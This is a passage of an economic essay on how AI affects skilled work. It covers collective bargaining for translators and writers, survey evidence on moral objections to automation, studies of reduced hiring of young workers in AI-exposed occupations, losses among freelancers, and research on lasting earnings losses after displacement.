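Doctorow would rather have sectoral bargaining, in which all the workers in an industry negotiate with all its employers, and he names translators among those it could protect. In an essay that The Living Library excerpted, he wrote that the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 had outlawed this for most American workers, which overstates the law. Employers may bargain together if they choose, as the studios do, but a union cannot force them to, and it generally cannot ask workers at other firms to strike in support.

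European law gives freelancers more freedom to bargain collectively. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a collective agreement that set fees for substitute musicians in Dutch orchestras. It held that competition law does not apply to such agreements if the self-employed people they cover are really in the position of employees. Guidelines that the European Commission published in 2022 extend this exemption to people who work alone and earn at least half their income from one client. The Commission also promised not to act against collective agreements between people who work alone and firms with ten or more staff.

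However, being allowed to bargain doesn't give workers bargaining power. A client who can use software, or hire a translator abroad who has not joined the agreement, loses little if the two sides can't agree on terms. Employees can have just as little power. If Dukaan's support staff had gone on strike, the chatbot would still have answered the customers. A contract is therefore worth most to workers who sign it before the software is good enough to replace them. The Writers Guild did so in 2023, but it will have to negotiate again in 2030, when much better software will be on the market.

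### What moral claims add

A strike depends partly on moral conviction. Each writer would be better off if everyone else went on strike while she kept her pay, so a union needs members who think that would be shameful. It also needs support from outsiders, and the guild credited "our union siblings" as well as its members in its own account. The guild's leaders presented the dispute as man against machine, according to Goethe-Institut's *Writers Take on AI in Hollywood Pen vs. Code*, and one striking writer told Brookings that they felt like "the canary in the coal mine". An argument about minimum fees alone would probably have persuaded fewer people.

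Evidence can partly show how many people such arguments can move. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Participants judged whether AI should do each job, first given its abilities at the time and then assuming it did the job better and more cheaply than people. They also rated from 1 to 7 how morally repugnant they found the use of AI, whatever its benefits.

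The public supported automating 30% of occupations with the AI of 2025, and 58% if AI was better and cheaper. Only 12% remained off limits on principle. Market Designer's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the abstract and some of the scores, lists clergy highest at 5.91, followed by childcare workers at 5.86. Biostatisticians scored 2.54 and search marketing strategists 2.31, close to file clerks at 2.17. Each occupation received only about 25 ratings, so individual scores are rough, but a gap of more than three points is hard to explain by chance.

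These results give analysts little reason to expect that people will be shocked when AI replaces them. Most of the objections were to AI that did the job badly, and those objections disappear as AI improves. The occupations that the public wanted to protect on moral grounds also tended to pay higher wages and disproportionately employed white workers and women, so this protection goes to people who may need it less.

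But the survey asked whether AI should do the work, not how employers should treat the people who used to do it. Someone could accept software doing biostatistics and still object if a firm deceived its biostatisticians into training the software, or kept all the savings. Unions would probably find more allies by arguing for fair treatment than by arguing, as Tilleczek does, that a practice such as translation is valuable in itself.

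English textile workers made both labour-market and moral claims to Parliament before the Luddites. In 1794 wool combers petitioned against a combing machine, arguing that one machine, tended by one adult and a few children, did the work of thirty men. They warned that they and their families would become a burden on the state. The shearmen, who finished woollen cloth by raising and trimming its surface, asked Parliament to enforce a sixteenth-century law against gig mills, machines that did the raising. Instead, Parliament suspended the old laws on the woollen trade every year from 1803 and repealed them in 1809. Cotton weavers reportedly collected 130,000 signatures for a minimum wage, but the House of Commons rejected a bill to introduce one in 1808, three years before the Luddites began to break machines.

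The weavers petitioned respectfully for years and achieved almost nothing, which seems to support the bargaining view, but they also had very little bargaining power. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to organise for higher wages, and few weavers could vote, so neither employers nor members of Parliament had much to lose by refusing them. Machine-breaking, which the historian Eric Hobsbawm called "collective bargaining by riot", also failed in the end, after Parliament made it punishable by death and the government sent in troops. The screenwriters' moral case was no better than the weavers', but they had a legal right to strike and employers who could not yet do without them. The weavers' experience suggests that the laws on who may organise matter as much as either argument or force, and changing such laws in a democracy takes a broad coalition.

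### Divided unions

Kung Feng, whose research at the University of California, Berkeley covered unions' public statements on AI, said in Tech Policy Press' *How Major Labor Unions Are Positioning on AI* that he saw "a lot of cohesion around worker voice". But unions disagree about how to use that voice. The national leadership of the American Federation of Teachers joined AI companies in a programme to train teachers. Critics inside the union told The Real News Network that it had done so without an informed debate among members, and that it was putting too much effort into helping teachers adapt and too little into organising them. The leadership could reply that AI will reach classrooms anyway, and that teachers should be there when companies design the tools.

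Data centres divide unions by trade. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reported that union leaders objected in April 2026 to a White House proposal to speed up data-centre permits. The building trades have generally been much keener on data centres, because their members build them. An electrician may get years of good work from a building whose computers will take work away from translators. Each union is doing its job by looking after its own members. Calling AI a labour issue cannot settle this dispute, because there are workers on both sides. To decide whose jobs should count for more, unions need either a moral argument or a deal with each other.

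The same goes for whether manual workers should defend professionals. Manual workers have less to fear from AI for now. In *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey in four countries, 40% of white-collar workers were worried that AI would replace them, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Manual workers also stand to gain from cheaper legal advice, and they may remember, as AbuMusab does, that hardly anyone called it theft when robots replaced workers in car plants.

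Manual workers still have some selfish reasons to help professionals. Analysts who lose their jobs will compete for other work, including well-paid manual jobs. Rules that make employers negotiate before introducing AI would also protect warehouse staff from monitoring software and lorry drivers from self-driving software. Manual workers have much less reason to support measures that help only professionals, such as stricter licensing or fees for old texts. A sensible deal would have each group support the other. Programmers could also offer to refuse to build systems that automate other people's jobs, though that refusal matters less every year as AI writes more of the code.

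## How much skilled work AI has displaced so far

Unions, governments and graduates would plan differently if they knew how much professional work AI had already taken over. The best-known forecast came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. His position has shifted several times since, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May 2026 he was more hopeful, suggesting that if AI does 90% of a job, the other 10% expands to fill a person's day. By June he thought lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology, and was asking for wage insurance and a universal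 basic income.

A month later Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that the company did not "see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. He found that unemployment had risen no faster among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers in less exposed jobs. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year, partly because there is no occupation on the Labor Department's list for which Claude handles every task, and because people who know their field get more out of Claude.

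Unemployment was still 4.2% in September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026), although employers added only 29,000 jobs that month. That is far below 10%, but Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, and only the earliest date in it has passed. McCrory's comparison supports his own conclusion better than it tests Amodei's forecast, which was mainly about entry-level jobs. American statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked has no occupation and appears in neither of McCrory's groups. By October, Anthropic itself had found tentative evidence of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations.

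### Fewer young people on the payroll

The most detailed evidence of an effect comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which handles the pay of one in six American workers, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure, based on an estimate of how many of a job's tasks a language model could speed up.

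Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. Just over half of that shortfall is a fall in employment, and the rest is growth that the exposed occupations missed.

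Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors therefore see no evidence of widespread displacement. An 11% fall in three and a half years is serious for the people looking for those jobs, but it is far less than half.

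The 19% shortfall is not directly comparable with the 16% decline reported earlier from the same research. The 16% came from a statistical model that tried to remove firm-wide changes, so that a few large employers in trouble could not produce the result. The 19% is a simple comparison of 89 with 110. On that measure the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in eleven months. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists' summary of their revision, reports that the firm-adjusted estimates still point the same way but now depend more on how the calculation is set up. This calls for some caution, because the adjusted estimate was the better protection against mistaking firms' general troubles for an effect of AI.

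The gap comes almost entirely from firms hiring fewer young people into the most exposed jobs, rather than from dismissals. Young people already in those jobs became less likely to leave or lose them after 2022, and the fall was at least as large as in the least exposed jobs. Base pay hardly changed. The Translation Bureau in Ottawa is also shrinking mostly without dismissals. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) notes that personnel executives say AI leads them to merge roles and avoid hiring more than to lay people off.

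### Signs that AI is involved

Because a gap between exposed and unexposed jobs could have many causes, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors looked for a sign specific to AI. They used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, which separate conversations where Claude does a task for someone from those where it helps someone do it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. In an occupation one standard deviation higher on this measure of handing tasks over, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew by about ten percentage points less. The association weakened steadily with age. In occupations where people mostly use Claude for help, employment of young workers did not fall in the same way, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

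The best evidence in the paper is that employment fell among young workers in jobs that people delegate to Claude, but not among older workers in the same jobs. Higher interest rates might hurt software firms more than restaurants, but it is hard to see why they would cause this pattern. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI substitutes for knowledge that people can write down and teach from a textbook, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and complements what people learn through practice.

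The evidence is weakest on education, because exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs. Employment among young workers had fallen by 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference halved to nine points when the economists allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, it was eight points, with a margin of error that included zero.

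Whether to make this adjustment depends on what one thinks hurt graduate employment. If something unrelated to AI hurt graduates in general, such as an oversupply of degrees, the adjustment is right and the effect of AI is smaller than it looks. If AI hurt graduate jobs because they consist of work it does well, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors accept that both readings are possible, but they found a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests that education does not fully explain the gap.

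Their sample also over-represents large firms and manufacturers, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

Government records partly support these findings. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used administrative records that match employers with employees. The records give each worker's industry but not their occupation, so Tucker compared industries state by state. In the most exposed fifth, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but it was stable in less exposed industries. As in the payroll study, most of the fall came from fewer hires.

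By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but the missing jobs had not come back. If an office of 100 young workers normally hires 20 a year, its hiring rate is 20%. If the office shrinks to 88 and hires 17 or 18, the rate is about 20% again, but the office still has 12 fewer young workers.

Tucker found that hires dropped almost immediately after ChatGPT's release. This counts against the AI explanation, because few firms can have reorganised their work around a new chatbot within months. Perhaps employers cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. But *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which employers saw evidence of what AI could do. They came to believe that it could automate more white-collar work, yet did not change their hiring plans to match. Tucker estimates that changes in interest-rate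 policy could explain up to a quarter of the fall in employment, which would leave about nine of the 12 points for other causes. He does not think the rate changes explain the sudden drop in hires.

### Counting the missing jobs

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by a former US commerce secretary, gives a much larger estimate of the losses. According to Irwin and Brown, it estimates that the United States has 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

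The size of the gap depends on the trend used. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, instead extended the trend from 2015 to 2019, when employment in finance, information, professional and business services grew by a steady 1.9% a year. His *Three Million Missing Jobs* estimates a gap of about 3 million. The longer period gives a smaller gap because it includes the 2008 financial crisis, which lowers its average growth. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) uses a third baseline, the decade to April 2023, when core white-collar sectors added an average of 49,000 jobs a month. They have lost 19,000 a month since, and the difference of 68,000 a month adds up to roughly 2.5 million jobs by the middle of 2026.

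Each of these figures measures the gap between what happened and a projection of past trends, so it includes the effects of everything that has gone wrong for office employers since then, not just jobs lost to AI. The report that gives the 1.5 million figure mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. White-collar employment also started to fall only five months after ChatGPT's release, when very few people could have lost their jobs to it. The same report contains a better clue to AI's effect. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries with widespread use of AI, but had hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

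### Trouble before ChatGPT

If AI caused the decline, conditions for workers in jobs exposed to AI should have worsened after ChatGPT launched. Frank and his colleagues used monthly records of unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to 2025 to estimate how likely people in each occupation were to be claiming. Workers in exposed jobs, such as programming, usually face a much lower risk than workers in unexposed ones, such as construction. This gap began to shrink in early 2022, several months before the launch, and had disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. After the launch, risk in exposed jobs levelled off instead of rising faster.

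The shrinking advantage closely followed the interest rate that the US Federal Reserve began to raise in March 2022. The period after ChatGPT's release looked very bad for exposed jobs, but the apparent effect of ChatGPT vanished when the researchers included interest rates in their calculation.

They also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated in 2021 or later entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates had, and the gap opened before the end of 2022. But graduates whose courses had covered more of the material that AI can handle found work faster after ChatGPT, and earned more in their first job if it was in a highly exposed occupation. This suggests that AI has not made their skills worthless.

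These findings are a good reason not to attribute every labour-market change since November 2022 to AI, but they are much weaker evidence about 2026. The LinkedIn data on first jobs end in December 2024 and the unemployment insurance claims in October 2025, before agents could do a day's programming unaided. Unemployment insurance also covers only people who had a job and lost it, so the claims can't show whether firms stopped hiring beginners. Frank and his co-authors used LinkedIn data for this reason, but they left out graduates who found no job within three years, the people most likely to have been shut out.

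Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that the exposed occupations did lose ground early, but only after gaining it during the pandemic. By November 2022 they were back near their pre-pandemic level, and they have since fallen below it. The gap has also kept widening for years after interest rates peaked. The two sides disagree most about whether exposed jobs are especially sensitive to interest rates. Frank and his co-authors conclude that they are. Tucker found that exposed industries are not particularly sensitive on average, though he studied industries and jobs, while Frank's team studied occupations and insurance claims.

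Young people in these jobs had similar setbacks before generative AI existed. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared the change in young people's employment in the industries now most exposed to the technology with the change in other industries, then subtracted the same difference for workers aged 35 to 44. The extra loss to the young was about 16% in the recent period, about 15% after the 2001 recession and about 18% after the 2008–09 recession.

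Young people in office industries lose jobs in hard times, with or without AI. But the present does not look much like a recession, with unemployment at 4.2%. Exposed industries also cut older workers in the earlier episodes, whereas this time the number of older workers there has held steady. Sceptics of an AI effect would have to explain why employers are treating beginners as they do in a slump, and those who blame AI would have to explain why the loss is no bigger than usual. Meng and Chen also found a much smaller fall, of about 2%, in a national household survey when they gave every combination of occupation, state and month the same weight. They conclude that the evidence is consistent with young people having less access to exposed jobs, but that it cannot be attributed to AI.

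### Studies that find no effect

Several careful studies have found no effect on employment. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks the mix of occupations in the American workforce, because large-scale automation by AI would reduce the number of people working in the jobs most at risk. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the Lab's first result, from 2025, as showing a broadly stable labour market over the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the Lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found no clear sign of an effect on employment.

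The evidence on recent graduates is mixed. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reported data suggesting that some of them, especially computer science graduates, face a job market as tough as in a major recession. Unemployment among new graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR. Yet Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment in the summer of 2026, the first summer when they thought AI was used widely enough at work to cause one. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. When they also counted people who had stopped looking but said they wanted a job, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but they still found no significant increase.

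Unemployment figures miss graduates who settle for jobs that need no degree. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that young graduates were more likely to be in such jobs in 2017 than they are today, which is some evidence that the figures don't understate the damage from AI. It concludes that AI exposure does not seem to be driving the weakness in young graduates' job market.

Most of these studies compare exposed occupations with unexposed ones, whether or not anyone in them uses AI. It would be better to compare workplaces that use it with similar ones that don't. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard have done this in Denmark, where they can link surveys about chatbots to official records. Frank and his co-authors report that in the second round of that research, almost everyone used chatbots where employers supported them, but there was no measurable effect on earnings.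 Young Danes did lose ground in some exposed jobs. If chatbots were replacing beginners, that decline should have been concentrated in the workplaces that encouraged chatbots, but Meng and Chen (2026) note in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that it was not.

American studies of firms have found conflicting results. One that Meng and Chen cite found that firms adopting AI slowed their hiring of juniors, while another found that firms adopting GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a fast-growing firm may both buy new tools and hire beginners because it is growing. The Danish comparison has this problem too, though probably to a lesser degree than a comparison of whole occupations.

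### What a null result can exclude

A null result, meaning a finding of no statistically clear effect, can occur even when AI has had some effect. It is stronger evidence of no effect when a large effect could have been expected and the study could measure it precisely.

A study can find no clear effect of AI on jobs even if employers have turned every hour it saved into job cuts. Suppose AI saves 2% of all working hours, and 4% in an occupation that uses it twice as much as average. If employers turned all those saved hours into job cuts, the occupation would have about 4% fewer jobs. Now suppose a study estimates the change in jobs at −1%, with a plausible range from −5% to +3%. The researchers would correctly report no clear effect because the range includes zero, but it also includes the 4% loss.

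Meng and Chen tested whether employment data could rule out that all the time workers saved with AI had been converted into job cuts. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers reported using generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their hours and saving 1.4% to 2.2%. When Meng and Chen re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison, they found that employment in exposed occupations had risen by about 1.3% relative to the others, with a range from −5.0% to +7.6%. If all the saved time had been converted into job cuts, relative employment would have fallen by roughly 4.6%, which is just inside that range. The margin is so thin that an earlier version of one of their calculations did exclude full conversion, but a more precise computer simulation reversed that result.

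The result is weaker than it may sound. The calculation relies on many assumptions, including that AI saves time in proportion to an occupation's measured exposure. Although the data cannot exclude full conversion, they do not show that it happened, since the same range includes a healthy rise in jobs. Meng and Chen say clearly that they have not identified any mechanism.

Their argument also shows how the Stanford and Yale findings can both be true. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample. If they are 8% of an exposed occupation and their numbers are 19% lower than they would have been, the occupation as a whole is only about 1.5% smaller (8% of 19%). That is well within the margin of error of a national survey, so a study of everybody in the occupation could easily miss the decline among its youngest workers.

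Denmark's null result rules out more, because the comparison is more precise. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, the share of staff using them was about 35 percentage points higher than in other workplaces, and users saved about 3% of their time, so those workplaces saved about 1% more of their hours. Young workers were about 8% of staff. The largest fall in that share that the Danish data allow is a third of a percentage point, or about 0.36% of all jobs. At most, then, employers turned roughly a third of the saved time into lost jobs for young people. This estimate also depends on assumptions, mainly that the extra users saved as much time as the typical user. It covers only differences between workplaces, so it would miss job losses among young Danes that were equal in both kinds because staff used chatbots whether or not their employer encouraged them.

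Full conversion may not be the worst case, because the surveys ask employees how long they spend using AI and so can miss work that AI does alone. When the Indian start-up Dukaan replaced most of its support staff with a chatbot, no employee had to operate it while it answered customers. As agents do more work by themselves, the hours that employees report will be a poorer measure of the hours that AI replaces. A firm may also cut jobs this year because it expects the software to be better next year.

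The same arithmetic shows roughly how far off Amodei's forecast still is. If AI saves about 2% of hours and American employers turned all of that time into job cuts, about 3 million of the country's 159 million jobs would go. Unemployment would rise from 4.2% to roughly 6% if everyone who lost a job kept looking for work. To reach 10%, AI would have to save about three times as much time, and employers would have to turn all of it into job cuts. That could happen by 2030, given how quickly the technology is improving, but it would require much wider use and a change in how employers respond.

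### Work that never appears on a payroll

The Stanford sample consists of full-time employees, mostly at larger firms that existed throughout the period. The researchers found similar patterns when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but they warn that ADP's clients may not fully represent new businesses. The sample may therefore miss a company that has used AI from the start and never hired a junior analyst. Payroll data also leave out freelancers, because the number of people on a firm's payroll doesn't change when it stops buying freelance translations. The book translators whose contracts Harlequin France ended would not have appeared in data of this kind, and neither would Sarah Michele.

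Records from online freelance marketplaces fill part of this gap. Hui, Reshef and Zhou, in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), compared freelancers on Upwork before and after the release of ChatGPT. Those in the most affected occupations, such as writing and editing, got about 2% fewer jobs a month than freelancers in less affected ones, and earned about 5% less. The larger fall in earnings suggests that the remaining jobs were also smaller or worse paid. An excellent record on the platform did not protect freelancers from these losses.

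In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu measured demand by counting the jobs that clients advertised on a large freelancing platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and programming had fallen by 21% relative to advertisements for work that depends on manual skills. After image generators arrived, advertisements for image creation fell by 17%. Demand for this work probably reacted faster than employment did because a client can drop a freelancer without notice or redundancy pay.

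Both studies cover the first months of a technology that has since become far more capable. Both also depend on one platform, where clients tend to buy small, well-defined pieces of work, the easiest kind to hand to software. It would be a mistake to apply their percentages to conference interpreters or to lawyers with regular clients. The drop in advertisements also overstates the loss of work if some clients moved elsewhere.

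The Society of Authors surveyed its members in January 2024 and received nearly 800 replies. About a third of the translators and a quarter of the illustrators who replied had lost work to generative AI, and 43% of the translators said it had reduced what they earned from their work. People who had lost work had more reason to answer, so the true shares among all members were probably lower. But the members were describing the AI of 2023, and AI has since become much better at their work.

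Experienced freelancers may well be losing work to AI, although payroll studies suggest that the losses fall mainly on people in their early twenties and that experienced workers are safe. Sarah Michele, for example, had been translating for years, and the successful freelancers on Upwork had the best records on the site. Freelancers have to win every job from clients who can now try the software first, and they lack the protection that a long-serving employee gets from a contract, colleagues who rely on her and a manager who would have to dismiss her.

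## Who bears the costs and whether they recover

An analyst who loses her job to AI may return to her old salary within a year or never earn as much again. Economists call a lasting loss of pay after an involuntary job loss "earnings scarring." They have studied it for more than thirty years, but nearly always among employees, so they know much more about laid-off analysts than about freelancers like Sarah Michele or graduates who never got a first job.

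### Measuring a lasting loss

Economists measure the pay that displaced workers lose by comparing them with similar workers who kept their jobs, and treat any widening of the gap between the two groups as the loss. Simply comparing a worker's pay before and after she lost her job could understate the loss. A failing firm often cuts overtime before it cuts staff, so her pay may already have been falling, and she would probably have had some raises if she had stayed.

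In *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) used official records from Pennsylvania to follow people who had spent at least six years at firms that then shrank by 30% or more. Those who left at the end of 1981 had earned an average of $21,868 a year in the late 1970s, $2,804 less than workers who stayed with their employers. In 1986 they earned $19,759, which was $8,008 less than those who stayed. Their own pay had fallen by $2,108, and the rest of the $5,203 increase in the gap came from raises that the other workers got and they did not.

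Everyone who left such firms between 1980 and 1986 lost, on average, about 25% of their earlier earnings five years later, and the loss had hardly shrunk since the third year. At most a quarter of it came from time out of work. Most came from lower pay in new jobs, even for people who stayed in the same narrow industry.

These were long-serving staff, and many had worked in steel. Such workers made up only about 18% of displaced workers nationally. Five years later, the earnings loss was 40% in primary metals, 14% in professional, business and entertainment services, and 3.5% in finance, insurance and property. The last two figures come from about 200 people each, so they are rough. Jacobson and his co-authors also left out the quarter of leavers who never appeared in the state's pay records again. Counting them as having no earnings would have added about 15 percentage points to the average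 loss, though some had surely moved away or started businesses.

*Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) reports that later research has mostly put the lasting loss at 15% to 25%.

### An analyst's loss in dollars

Suppose an analyst on $90,000 loses her job, spends six months out of work and then takes a job that pays $65,000. She loses $45,000 while she is jobless and $25,000 a year after that. Over twenty years the yearly gap adds up to $500,000, but money she would have received in the 2040s is worth less than money now, because money now can earn interest. At 3% a year, the value today is:

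$25,000 × (1 − 1.03⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.03 ≈ $372,000

Including the $45,000, she has lost about $417,000, more than four and a half years of her old salary, before taxes and any benefits. The total depends heavily on how the gap changes after she finds work.

| Yearly gap in pay after she finds a job | Value today over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Stays at $25,000 | $372,000 |
| Starts at $25,000 and shrinks by $2,500 a year until it disappears | $122,000 |
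| Starts near $25,000 and grows, because her old job would have brought a 1% raise every year and the new one brings none | $507,000 |
| 14% of her old pay, as in Pennsylvania's professional and business services | $191,000 |
| 3.5% of her old pay, as in Pennsylvania's finance firms | $47,000 |

The Pennsylvanian figures suggest that a 28% pay cut is unusually bad for an office worker. But Pennsylvania's finance workers were looking for jobs in an industry that was growing fairly fast, whereas white-collar employment has been falling since April 2023. The 3.5% loss is therefore probably too optimistic an estimate for an analyst looking for work today.

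### Why colleagues fare so differently

Hanushek and his co-authors estimated the loss for each worker in all the firms that closed in West Germany between 2000 and 2005. The most common loss over five years was only three months' pay, which for the analyst would be $22,500. About a quarter came out ahead. A minority had catastrophic losses, which raised the average. If eight people lose $20,000 each and two lose $400,000 each, the average loss is $96,000, although nobody loses close to that amount.

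Age, sex and education explained little of the difference. Even people who had done the same job at the same firm had very different outcomes. Those who did well tended to change occupation, industry or region right away, while those who did badly made about as many changes, but later. Hanushek and colleagues think that luck and qualities missing from official records explain much of the difference.

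In the United States, too, Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025) found in *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses* that workers who spent little or no time jobless after a mass layoff lost no earnings on average, while those who were jobless for a long time had large and lasting losses and tended to end up at lower-paying firms. The analyst's six months without work are therefore a bad sign, though they may not have caused her lower pay, since employers probably hire the people with the best prospects first.

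Displaced workers also lose earnings because a person may be worth more to her old employer than to any other. An experienced analyst knows which of her firm's databases are unreliable and what its clients worry about, and most of that is useless elsewhere. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers’ Long-Term Earnings Losses*, attributed more than half of the fall in wages to the end of a good match of this kind, and only 17% to leaving an employer that paid everybody well.

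Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They measured this change by how quickly each occupation added computer and software requirements to its online job advertisements. In a summary for general readers, they explain that people who lost jobs in the fastest-changing occupations lost the most pay. New jobs in their old occupation required skills they didn't have, so they moved to occupations where their old skills were still useful but they earned less.

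Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs have made the most direct estimate of how workers fare after technology displaces them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, reported that they followed more than 20,000 Americans and identified the occupations that technology had shrunk most in each decade since 1980. People who lost jobs in those occupations took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and often settled for more routine jobs. Over the next ten years, their real earnings grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job. If the analyst's pay would otherwise have risen by 30%, to $117,000, this shortfall would leave her earning about $108,000, which is a substantial loss but much smaller than the one in the example.

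Younger, urban and college-educated workers lost about half as much, because they changed occupation more easily and moved into more analytical work. A 28-year-old programmer could do the same if analytical work is still available. But AI now does a lot of that work, so moving into it may be harder than it was for people displaced by earlier software.

An economy can recover from job losses much sooner than the people who lost the jobs. Goldman Sachs Research expects AI to raise American unemployment by only half a percentage point during the transition and calls the effect transitory. That forecast could be right even if displaced workers take much longer to recover, because people who take worse jobs are no longer unemployed.

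The latest official figures cover workers displaced since AI came into wide use, though they don't show whether AI was the cause. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years because their employer closed or moved, had too little work or abolished their post. By January 2026, 65.3% of the managers and professionals among them had jobs again, the same share as among production and transport workers. Among all the displaced workers who had moved from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, compared with 62% two years earlier. The 49% overstates recovery because it ignores the raises people would have had if they had stayed.

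### Who could cope with losing a job

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimated which workers would cope best if AI displaced them. They compared 356 occupations on four points:

- typical savings after debts, leaving out homes, cars and businesses;
- how closely the skills resemble those that other occupations need, with more weight for occupations that are large or growing;
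- how many jobs there are in the areas where the workers live;
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

Each point counts equally toward a score out of 100. Workers in an occupation that scores 75 are, on average, better placed than 75% of the American workforce.

The quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI has 37.1 million people. Of those, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, and 6.1 million are in occupations that rank in the bottom quarter for it. Among the most exposed occupations, financial analysts score 99 for capacity to adapt, interpreters and translators 29, and general secretaries 14.

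High exposure therefore doesn't mean high vulnerability. AI is good at office work, and many office workers are well paid, live in big cities and have savings. A lawyer and her secretary may lose work to the same program, but the lawyer can probably pay her mortgage for a year while she looks for another job. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) find in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that the 6.1 million are mostly clerical workers and that 86% of them are women. This makes AbuMusab's complaint that public sympathy follows class look fairer.

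The evidence for these factors is uneven. It is strong for place and for age, at least among older workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 57% of displaced workers aged 55 to 64 had jobs again, compared with 73% of those aged 25 to 54. In the Pennsylvania study, people who lost their jobs in Pittsburgh in 1982, during a slump, were still losing 34% of their earlier pay five years later, compared with 19% for those who lost theirs in Philadelphia in 1985. The vulnerable occupations that Manning and colleagues identify are most common in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie in Wyoming and Springfield in Illinois, where universities and governments employ many clerks and there may be few other large employers.

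Savings help displaced workers cope with lost income more than they help them recover it. People with savings cut their spending less and can search for longer, but Manning and Aguirre found little evidence in earlier research that a longer search leads to a better-paid job. Transferable skills probably do more for later pay. One study Manning and Aguirre review found that people who moved to jobs requiring more skill caught up within seven years, while those who moved to less skilled jobs never did.

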